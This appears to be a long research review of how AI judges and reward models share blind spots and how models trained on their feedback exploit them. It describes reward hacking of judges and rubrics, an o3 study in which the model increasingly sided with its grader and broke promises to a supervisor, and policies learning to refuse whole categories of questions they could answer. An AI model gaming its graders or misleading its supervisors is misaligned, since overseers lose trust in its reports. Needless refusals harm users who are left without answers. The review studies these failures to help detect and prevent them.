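A reward model keeps some of the leanings of the language model it started as. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built from Llama gave relatively high scores to words about freedom and achievement, while those built from Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about love and relationships. The Llama and Gemma models had the same leanings before any preference training.

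The ten reward models also differed in their training data, so the researchers trained their own from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 human comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed only during about the first third of training. With roughly 100,000 comparisons, the gap became small, but a reward model built from Qwen still differed from both.

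This was a controlled experiment in which only the base model varied, but it covered only values expressed in single words. A reward model might also inherit a bias toward confident prose or a failure to penalize missing caveats from its base model, but the study didn't test that.

### Models from different developers make the same mistakes

If base models were the main cause, evaluators from different families should have different blind spots. In practice their mistakes overlap a lot.

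Measuring the overlap takes some care, because two accurate models will agree on most questions anyway. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82% by chance. A standard measure, error consistency, asks how much of the remaining room for agreement they use:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

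Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which the two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. If the results match on 91% of questions and chance alone would give 82%, then $k = (0.91 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) = 0.09/0.18 = 0.5$.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure so that two different wrong answers count as disagreement. They applied it to 130 models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, comparing each model with others of similar ability from different developers. Mistakes overlapped more among more accurate models, and question difficulty explained little of this trend.

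Nine models also marked open-ended answers from 39 models without a reference answer. Every judge gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of answers from a smaller Qwen model as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Goel and colleagues point out that this is a correlation. Showing causation would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

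Evaluators with very different designs can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared three LLM judges with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. In the 84 cases where Jev, one of the decision models, was most confident in a wrong answer, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time. Independent errors would have produced about 50%. The rate was 97.2% when the LLM judges were asked for more reasoning, and 94.8% with more expensive models from the same companies.

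The cause could be similar training or a shared reluctance to give top marks. The human raters could also have followed conventions that nobody wrote into the rubric, in which case the judges' apparent errors partly reflect gaps in their instructions. The researchers say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data. At least some of the shared errors are avoidable, though. On essays by learners of English, the LLM judges matched the human label only 14% to 30% of the time, while the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, matched it 51.0% of the time, about as often as an individual human rater.

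### The newest judges make fewer errors but share more of them

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared groups of judges on the same two sets of response pairs, one from RewardBench 2 and one from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about safety. An error correlation of 0 means one judge's mistakes give no information about another's.

| Judges | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench error correlation | Safety accuracy | Safety error correlation |
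|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 65% | 0.29 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 65% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 71% | 0.60 |

On RewardBench, the newest judges made about a quarter as many errors as the small ones, but on safety they were only slightly better. In both cases, the newest judges' errors overlapped much more than the small judges' did, even though the newest judges came from three different companies.

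This limits what a second opinion is worth. The researchers estimate the number of independent judges that would give as much statistical information as $n$ judges with error correlation $\rho$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

For the three newest judges on RewardBench, the effective number of independent votes is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4. They are still the best group to use, since their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. But agreement among all three is much weaker confirmation than agreement among three independent judges would be.

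Some of the overlap in the judges' errors may come from wrong labels in the benchmark. Suppose 4% of the human labels are wrong and each judge independently misjudges 4% of pairs. The judges would appear to be 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.46, because they would all be marked wrong for judging the mislabelled pairs correctly. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and found little change, but they tested this only on the small judges, which make so many errors of their own that a few bad labels have little effect. Their results don't identify a cause of the overlap, but they do count against GRPO training as one, since it slightly reduced the correlation between the errors of three small models.

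The kinds of error have also partly changed. A confident tone hardly affected Claude Opus 4.6 in Yin and colleagues' test, but invented studies still misled it. Gemini 3 Pro deducted too little for errors it had identified.

### Tools supply evidence, but the judge may not use it

If the blind spots came only from missing knowledge, giving evaluators tools should remove them. An agent judge can run code, query databases and read files to check another AI agent's work. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a judge keeps to the evidence it finds. They ran four judges on five sets of tasks where an automatic check had established whether the agent succeeded. They then ran the judges again with one sentence added to the prompt, saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict.

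In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and passed the work. When the prompt included the false note, the judge again confirmed all 200 rows but failed the work. Across the judges and task sets, the note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 10%.

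A panel of three language models compared the judges' investigations with and without the note. It concluded that in 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals and 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's, the judge had investigated normally and stated the right conclusion, then changed its verdict to match the note. The smaller open-weight judges more often stopped investigating early or invented support for the note. The Claude judges reversed themselves more often after longer investigations. However, the correlation was weak, and longer investigations may indicate harder cases.

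Some deference to an expert is reasonable. When Sonnet 4.6's original verdict was wrong, a note contradicting it led the model to correct the verdict 30% of the time, although only about a third of such corrections came from a better investigation. Warning the judge not to rely on earlier reviews cut harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but also cut helpful ones from 30% to 12%.

The experiment showed that a judge can have decisive evidence, describe it correctly and still give the wrong verdict. But it tested susceptibility to a planted opinion, so it doesn't show that agent judges underweight accuracy in ordinary use.

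### Why agreement with crowd workers can't certify an evaluator

Developers often validate an evaluator by checking how well it agrees with ordinary people's preferences. This can reveal biases that people don't share. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, for example, comparing reward models with people exposed the models' bias toward padding and jargon. But the method fails for flaws that people also miss, such as confident factual errors.

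Ranking AI judges by their agreement with crowd workers can put a worse judge ahead of a better one. Suppose that in 80 of 100 pairs of responses, the better response is obvious to everyone. In the other 20, one response is confident but contains an error that experts catch and crowd workers miss. A judge that shares the crowd's bias will agree with the crowd on all 100 pairs but with the experts on only 80. A judge that catches every error will agree with the experts on all 100 but rank lower, because it agrees with the crowd on only 80.

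Experts are a better standard for accuracy because they can check the facts and have time to do so, but they still disagree. Krumdick and colleagues' annotators reached no usable consensus on 14% of responses, even with a reference answer to mark against. Agreement between models can hide such disputes. In Akarajaradwong and colleagues' study of Thai bar exam answers, the examiners gave one answer 1, 7 and 8 points out of 10, while Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5.

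## How do blind spots reach models trained on AI feedback?

A model trained on AI feedback picks up the evaluator's errors when exploiting them is an easier way to earn reward than writing better answers. In experiments, small models learned to write wrong answers that LLM judges accept, and to refuse questions they could have answered correctly. We know much less about large commercial models, because their developers publish little about how they train them.

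### Averaging removes noise but leaves bias

The score that an evaluator gives to a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has three parts:

$$s(x,y) = q(x,y) + b(x,y) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $q$ is the response's true quality by the chosen standard, $b$ is bias and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Noise changes at random each time the evaluator grades the same response, and it averages to zero. Bias is the error that remains in the average. Averaging $n$ grades of the same response divides the noise's standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$ but doesn't change the bias.

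In the earlier example of a judge that gave too much weight to style, the polished but inaccurate Response A was worth 0.51 to the user and scored 0.825, a bias of +0.315. The accurate Response B was worth 0.80 and scored 0.585, a bias of −0.215. If each score also had noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, the judge would pick A about 71% of the time. Averaging 16 scores for each response would increase the rate of this wrong choice to about 99%.

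Training does this kind of averaging automatically, because even a short run uses thousands of scores. The noise mostly cancels, and the policy's average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[s] = \mathbb{E}[q] + \mathbb{E}[b].$$

A change in the policy's answers therefore raises its reward whenever the change increases bias more than it lowers quality. Suppose a more confident tone raises bias by 0.3, and the unsupported claims that come with it lower quality by 0.1. Training reinforces the change even though the answers are worse. It is also hard for a model to learn a missing fact from a score but easy for it to change its tone, which may be one reason models often become overconfident in training.

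An evaluator's bias affects the trained model only if it raises some responses' scores more than others, because only the differences between scores matter in training. The model must also sometimes write responses that benefit from the bias, or training has nothing to reinforce.

Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the rule of thumb that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while AI preference data have low noise and high bias. That makes AI feedback easier to start with, but its errors are systematic. "Low bias" understates the problem with human data, since crowd workers often overlooked confidently stated factual errors in Hosking and colleagues' study. According to Liu and colleagues, a key question about RLAIF is how the AI's bias affects what the policy learns.

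### Training a policy against a frozen judge

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. The reward came from an LLM judge that read the problem and the solution, without the correct answer, and estimated whether the final answer was right. The judge stayed frozen while the policy, the model being trained, changed. Wang tested the policies on 200 problems not used in training. The table shows results for six of the twelve combinations of policy and judge, before training and after 150 steps.

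| Policy | Judge | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo 2 1B | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.02 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.25 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.69 → 0.90 | 0.61 → 0.59 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.61 → 0.61 |

With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's acceptance rate rose from 0.57 to 0.91 while its accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25. The weakest judges eventually accepted nearly all the responses from a policy that was very rarely correct.

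Better judges limited the damage but did not prevent it. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted about a fifth of the policies' wrong answers at the start of training and about half late in training. One of those later mistakes was on a problem that asked for the total number of pictures drawn if Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The 1.5B policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The judge accepted this answer with a score of 0.82 out of 1.

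Across model families, a judge's size was a poor predictor of how much its acceptance of wrong answers rose. Wang measured this rise as a share of the largest possible rise. Among judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, it was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training generally showed smaller rises on this measure.

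To check whether the judge was responsible for the lack of improvement, Wang repeated the training with a reward for correct answers. The 1.5B policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges had kept it from improving. The 0.5B policy gained only 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), which could be noise, so we can't blame the judge for that policy's failure to improve. However, the correct-answer reward caused no collapse like the one to 0.09 or 0.02.

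A developer who watched only the training data could have missed the problem. Models usually pick each word partly at random during training, and the accuracy of these samples rose in 11 of the 12 combinations. In the four combinations Wang checked, most of the rise came from the policy giving its usual answer more consistently. After 50 steps with the 3B-parameter judge, the 1.5B-parameter policy's random samples were 23 points more accurate on new problems, but its most likely answers improved by only 3.5 points, well within the noise.

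### Errors that also fool other judges

A model trained on AI feedback might learn only the quirks of its judge, in which case a different judge would catch its errors. Zhou (2026) tested this in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* by training Qwen3-4B on its own judgments of its answers to school mathematics problems. The prompt told the model to answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. Over two rounds of training, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When the model was instead rewarded for correct answers, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's acceptance rate did not become inflated.

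Zhou then gave the policy's wrong answers to judges that had played no part in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

The errors had become more convincing to every judge. Of the 255 wrong answers that all three families newly accepted after training, 117 replaced answers that none of the three had accepted before. The problem was worse when the three judges were used together as the reward. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not part of the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

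How much a judge can overstate a policy's accuracy depends on how often the policy is wrong. If $a$ is the policy's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and $m$ the share of right answers it rejects, then

$$\text{acceptance} - a = (1-a)f - am \le 1-a.$$

A policy that is right 20% of the time can therefore appear up to 80 points more accurate than it is, and for Zhou's policy the gap was 74 points. When the prompt let the model reason first, its accuracy was between 76% and 88%, and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. The 74-point gap thus comes from a model deliberately handicapped by not being allowed to reason first. Such a gap would matter in practice for tasks at the edge of a model's ability, where the model is often wrong without any handicap.

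The outcome also varied between runs. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge. Acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs, with no significant change in accuracy, but did not rise in the other two.

The judge made these mistakes even though it could do the mathematics. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when it could reason, yet accepted 72% of the trained policy's wrong answers even when the prompt told it to recompute the solution. When it had to write down its own answer before using the policy's, it accepted only 1.2%. Zhou also used a version of this check as the training reward. The judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy did not improve. This remedy needs a judge that can solve the task and an answer that is easy to compare with the judge's own.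 On programming problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter judge gave slightly less reliable verdicts when it had to commit to its own solution first.

### Errors about single answers mostly stay put

In both studies, judges accepted more wrong answers on problems the policies had not trained on, so the policies must have learned something general. But judges also make isolated mistakes, such as accepting one wrong date. If a judge gives the same score every time, grading the answer again won't reveal the mistake. Does training on such errors change how the policy answers other questions?

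*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) investigated this in 814 training runs. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one earned 0 and "I don't know" earned 0.5, so answering earned more on average only if the chance of acceptance was above 50%. Each run used 750 questions for training and about 750 others for testing. The evaluators included an answer key, five judges about the same size as the trained models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and artificial graders whose errors the researchers set by hand.

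One artificial grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern that a policy could detect. After policies were trained with this grader, it accepted 83% to 85% of their wrong answers on the training questions, because they had memorised which wrong answers it accepted. On new questions it accepted 35% to 36%, as expected by chance.

Errors that follow a visible pattern spread much further. The table compares how several kinds of error affect new questions with how they affect the training questions.

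| Evaluator's error | Share of the training effect that appears on new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepts arbitrary wrong answers | 1% |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Rejects right answers because the judge is strict | 17–27% |
| Accepts wrong answers if they are long | 67% |
| Rejects right answers to chosen types of question | 77–87% |

An error tied to a recognisable type of question or answer therefore acts as bias, whereas an isolated error acts much like noise once training moves on to new questions, even if the judge repeats it every time.

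The evaluator's knowledge barely carried over to new questions either. Policies trained with the answer key did no better on them than the untrained model did with a simple rule, which was to sample 32 answers to each question and say "I don't know" where they agreed least. Using Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge did not clearly improve on this rule. Yue and Vance estimate that an evaluator's knowledge corrects about one in a hundred answers to new questions. This makes sense for factual questions, since learning one country's capital doesn't help a model know another's.

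### How twelve verdicts removed a category

A judge that accepts too many answers trains a policy to answer everything, so Yue and Vance made the judges stricter. In the strictest setting, each judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. For the judge built on Qwen3.5-9B, this meant accepting only answers it considered more than 98% likely to be correct. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 96%.

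Seventeen of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a state that no longer exists. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 other former states that were not in the training data. After training, it responded "I don't know" when asked about 98% of them, including the Ottoman Empire, Yugoslavia and South Vietnam. It still answered 99% of the questions about present-day countries.

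Strictness explains part of this loss. When Yue and Vance trained Llama with random rejections until it was about as cautious overall, it refused 54% of the former-state capitals. To isolate the effect of the twelve verdicts, they built a more lenient grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did. It copied the Qwen judge's rejections except on the twelve former-state answers, where they set the verdicts by hand. Llama refused an average of 5% of the new former-state capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers (0% to 13% across three runs), and 90% when it rejected them all (79% to 100% across three runs).

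Another test used a stricter grader, which copied the rejections of a Mistral judge, and varied the number of rejected answers.

| Former-state answers rejected in training | New former-state capitals refused by Llama | Refused by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 of 12 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |

After training with the strict judges, the policies could still name most of the former-state capitals they had refused to give. When the researchers blocked "I don't know" and similar phrases, Llama gave the right answer for 95% of these capitals and Qwen for 90%.

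Llama also distinguished between question types more sharply than its judges did. A strict OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. After training on these verdicts, Llama refused 89% of questions about former states and only 5% of those about present-day ones. The reward probably explains some of this. If a policy can recognise a type of question but can't predict individual verdicts, it maximises its reward by refusing every question of that type when the judge accepts less than half of the answers, and by answering every one when the judge accepts more than half. This can't be the full explanation, because rejecting only 4 of the 12 answers was enough to make Llama refuse 85% of the category.

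A panel of judges did not help. Yue and Vance used the majority vote of five judges and made it equally strict. The panel told right answers from wrong ones better than its members did, but it still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 former-state answers. The resulting policies refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they had known. The judges shared the bias, so voting preserved it, just as averaging does in the formula.

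Overall statistics would not have revealed the loss. Policies trained with the strict judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, while equally cautious policies trained with random rejections withheld 26.6. However, the judges' rejections concentrated the refusals on particular categories of question. Counting a judge's rejections by question type before training would have given some warning.

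The effect extended beyond former states. On new questions asking which country a place is in, Llama refused to answer 83% of those it had confidently known, compared with 42% after training with equally strict random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key. Even without extreme strictness, when the Qwen judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama refused an average of 42% of the questions about former-state capitals, though individual runs ranged from 10% to 68%.

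Training without any judge avoided most of the loss. Yue and Vance rewarded each policy for giving the answer that most of its samples from before training had agreed on, or for "I don't know" when fewer than 20 of 32 agreed. On average, the results came within 0.2 points out of 100 of those from training with the answer key, and the policies refused only about a tenth of the questions about former-state capitals. The method did worse for Qwen on one dataset, where the model's samples often agreed on a wrong answer.

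### Length spreads too, sometimes for the better

A policy rewarded for a form, such as a long answer, can use that form on any question. When Yue and Vance trained policies with a grader that usually accepted wrong answers of five words or more, the policies gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

An evaluator's preference for length can improve a model's answers as well as bias them, so its effect on the final model has to be measured. On one dataset, training with an OLMo judge led Llama to answer in full sentences, about twice as long as before. Among the questions that Llama had previously got wrong and still answered, about a third were now right, compared with 12% after training with the answer key. The judge had not supplied the missing facts. Writing a full sentence apparently helped Llama produce facts it already had, although a few of the corrections depended on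 generous marking.

### How can AI feedback match human feedback?

These failures seem to conflict with the best-known evidence in favour of AI feedback. Lee and colleagues trained small PaLM 2 models to summarise Reddit posts and hold helpful conversations. Some learned from human preferences and others from the preferences of a larger PaLM 2 model. Human raters then compared both groups' outputs with those of the model before this training.

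For summaries, raters preferred the model trained on AI feedback to the original model 71% of the time, and the one trained on human feedback 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. When raters compared the two trained models directly, they preferred the one trained on AI feedback 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for dialogue, neither significantly different from a tie. In a separate test of harmlessness, raters judged 88% of responses harmless after training on AI feedback, 76% after training on human feedback and 64% before either. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

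The comparison shows that AI feedback can produce responses that people like as much as those from human feedback. It provides little evidence about flaws that people overlook, because people also judged the final responses. Lee and colleagues asked raters to rank summaries separately for accuracy, coverage and coherence, but used only 70 examples and found no significant difference. They noticed that human feedback sometimes led to invented details where AI feedback did not, such as an author's age that wasn't in the post. They also warned that AI feedback could transfer the labeller's biases to the model being trained and amplify them.

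A rater can also check a short summary against the post, and a model that summarises better will usually get better ratings from both the raters and the labeller. In the mathematics experiments, the policies had little room to improve, and the judges made many errors that the policies could exploit. AI feedback can therefore work well for summarisation and fail for mathematics without contradiction.

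### Do the results apply to the largest models?

The policies in the studies by Wang, Zhou, and Yue and Vance had at most 14 billion parameters, and almost all the training was on questions with one short answer. Having that answer made it possible to know when the judge was wrong, but most chatbot conversations don't have one. Yue and Vance tried to extend their test to a task about refusing requests, but the judges' rejections were not concentrated in particular categories, so the experiment could not show whether such a bias would spread. None of the three studies tested rewards based on rubrics, which developers now use for many open-ended tasks.

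Training choices also matter. Yue and Vance penalised policies for moving far from the original model, as many developers do, while Wang did not. Without the penalty, two of Yue and Vance's Llama runs with a lenient judge lost about half their accuracy.

Developers rarely disclose enough to show which of these conditions apply to their models. Lambert describes industry practice as more opaque than the research literature and notes that companies still see human data as a major advantage. Many published training recipes mix human and AI feedback, which may limit the bias from either source.

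*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides the most direct look at training inside a laboratory. The researchers examined versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four stages of a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. They tested whether the model had learned to do what its developers intended or whatever it expected the grader to reward. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

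To separate the two, the researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped those preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task.

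| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | When the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version sided with the grader far more than the early one, and a second test, about falsifying reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law on harmless questions of coding style. Averaged over 14 tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while its preferences among the other three changed little. The evidence for growth was weak on some individual tests. The researchers checked several other explanations, including that a later version might simply absorb the documents better, and found none that accounted for the results.

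In the smaller experiments, policies could learn only from errors the evaluator made during training. But a model that predicts what its grader will reward could exploit a blind spot it has never been rewarded for, if it learns about the blind spot in some other way. The study did not test whether o3 learned any particular AI judge's errors, and it used versions of o3 other than the one OpenAI released.

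Højmark and colleagues cite a related report by Anthropic that early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers to suit. A monitor of that model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

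## Do written rubrics prevent the problem?

Written rubrics remove one cause of the problem but do not prevent it. A rubric sets how much each quality counts, so the judge no longer has to decide. But the judge can still credit a response for something it doesn't contain, and nobody can list every way a response might go wrong. In medicine, models trained on rubric scores learned to write long answers that meet more criteria, while strong judges working without the rubric mostly preferred answers from the model without that training.

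### How a rubric becomes a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes a common way to build the reward. A language model reads a question and a reference answer, then writes 7 to 20 criteria and labels each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. During training, a judge checks the policy's response against the criteria. In one common version, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|},$$

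where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets it and 0 otherwise. A negative weight marks a fault, and a response earns those points by avoiding it.

In an invented example, someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks what to do about a headache.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding | +5 | Yes | No |
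| Suggests rest and fluids | +3 | No | Yes |
| Recommends aspirin | −2 | No | No |
| **Reward** | | (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7 | (3 + 2) / 10 = 0.5 |

Response B earns no reward for style, because style isn't on the list. But if B also says "check with a pharmacist before taking anything new" and the judge accepts this as the warning, its reward rises to 1.0. Response A could also reach 1.0 by suggesting rest and fluids, even if it added three false claims about headaches, because no criterion covers those claims.

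### Credit for things the response doesn't contain

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. At Scale AI, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions or 19,800 science questions, with rubrics written by language models. The training judge was either the weak GPT-4o-mini or the much stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses with the same rubrics but took no part in training.

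To find out what the policy was learning, the researchers compared its responses every 25 training steps and listed the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
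| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | 63% → 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, nearly two thirds of the policy's new credit was for criteria that the panel judged unmet. This share can rise simply because genuine improvements run out, which seems to be part of what happened, since the panel's score levelled off while the weak judge's kept rising. The share increased similarly for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

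The policy trained with the weak judge also declined after early gains on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 in the first 200 steps, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.316.

The panel consists of language models, so it makes mistakes too. When the researchers compared the graders with human experts on a separate set of responses, the panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3 on a measure that weights passes and fails equally. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80, and GPT-4o-mini 74.5 to 76.3. These scores confirm that GPT-4o-mini was the weaker training judge, but they don't show that the panel was better than GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger one. In some of the strong judge's 15% to 28%, the judge may have been right and the panel wrong, although requiring all three panel members to agree makes this less likely. The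 researchers also ran each setting only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

The wrong credits, 53,447 in all, fall into three groups of similar size. The examples here are invented.

| Judge's mistake | Share | Criterion | What the response does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | Warns against both ibuprofen and aspirin | Warns only against ibuprofen |
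| Infers something the response never states | 34.6% | Warns against ibuprofen | Recommends paracetamol |
| Accepts a related idea or the general topic | 29.4% | States that ibuprofen can cause bleeding | Says that medicines can interact |

In each case, the judge fails to notice that something is missing, which fits the earlier finding that judges miss most omissions. The weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but its errors were distributed in almost the same proportions.

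A judge that agrees more closely with frontier models is not always better for training. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 models with a range of judges and had three frontier models grade the results. On HealthBench, Qwen3 8B scored 0.46 after training with Grok 4.20, 0.45 with the inexpensive Gemma 4 26B, and 0.37 with GPT-OSS-20B, even though GPT-OSS-20B agreed more closely with the frontier models than Grok 4.20 did. One very weak judge left a 1.7-billion-parameter model well below its untrained score. These scores all come from rubrics, so they can't reveal damage that the rubrics don't cover.

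### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, it is hard to tell which of a judge's biases the policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by planting known biases. They added a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary rubric score if the response had a chosen feature. The features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the response itself.

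Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight combinations of feature and dataset. On an instruction-following dataset, the exploitation began after 116 training steps for the favoured words, 301 for the format and 478 for self-praise. It tended to start earlier when the feature was already more common in good responses than in bad ones, perhaps because training for quality also made the feature more common.

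Exploiting the bias reduced the model's real performance. After training on HealthBench with the ordinary reward, the model scored 47.4 on that benchmark. With the added bonus for self-praise, it scored 36.1, lower than the 42.8 it scored before training. A bias in a rubric judge can therefore make a model worse, but natural biases are probably weaker than the 0.5 bonus used in this experiment.

The researchers also built an agent that reads training logs and looks for the step at which exploitation begins. Because they planted the biases themselves, they had a reference starting step to check the agent's answer against.

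### A warning sign that needs no panel

Grading every criterion with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy. They show the policy the rubric and have it write ten responses to each question. They then calculate how likely the policy would be to write each response $y$ to question $x$ with the rubric $C$ in the prompt and without it:

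$$\Delta = \text{average of } \frac{\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)}{\text{length of } y}.$$

The gap $\Delta$ is normally negative, because seeing the rubric makes these responses more likely. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such responses without the rubric.

The gap tracked the panel's score during training, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other, while the judge's own score kept rising almost to the end. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training. The benefit in these experiments was small, though. Across three sizes of policy, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when following the weak judge. The gap measures progress towards satisfying the rubric, so it can't detect a fault that the rubric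 leaves out.

### Dropping criteria and combining judges

Another approach is to make the judge's errors harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single shortcut earned a reward every time. All responses to the same question kept the same criteria, which made their scores comparable. GPT-4o-mini judged responses during training, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policies on two other benchmarks.

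For every model and benchmark, at least one of the two dropout rates raised the stronger judge's score late in training, by between 1.7 and 7.0 points. The largest gain was on ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions, where Qwen3-8B averaged 57.4 with half the criteria removed and 50.4 without dropout. But the run without dropout had peaked at 67.5 much earlier. Dropout slowed the decline, but stopping training near the peak would have avoided most of it.

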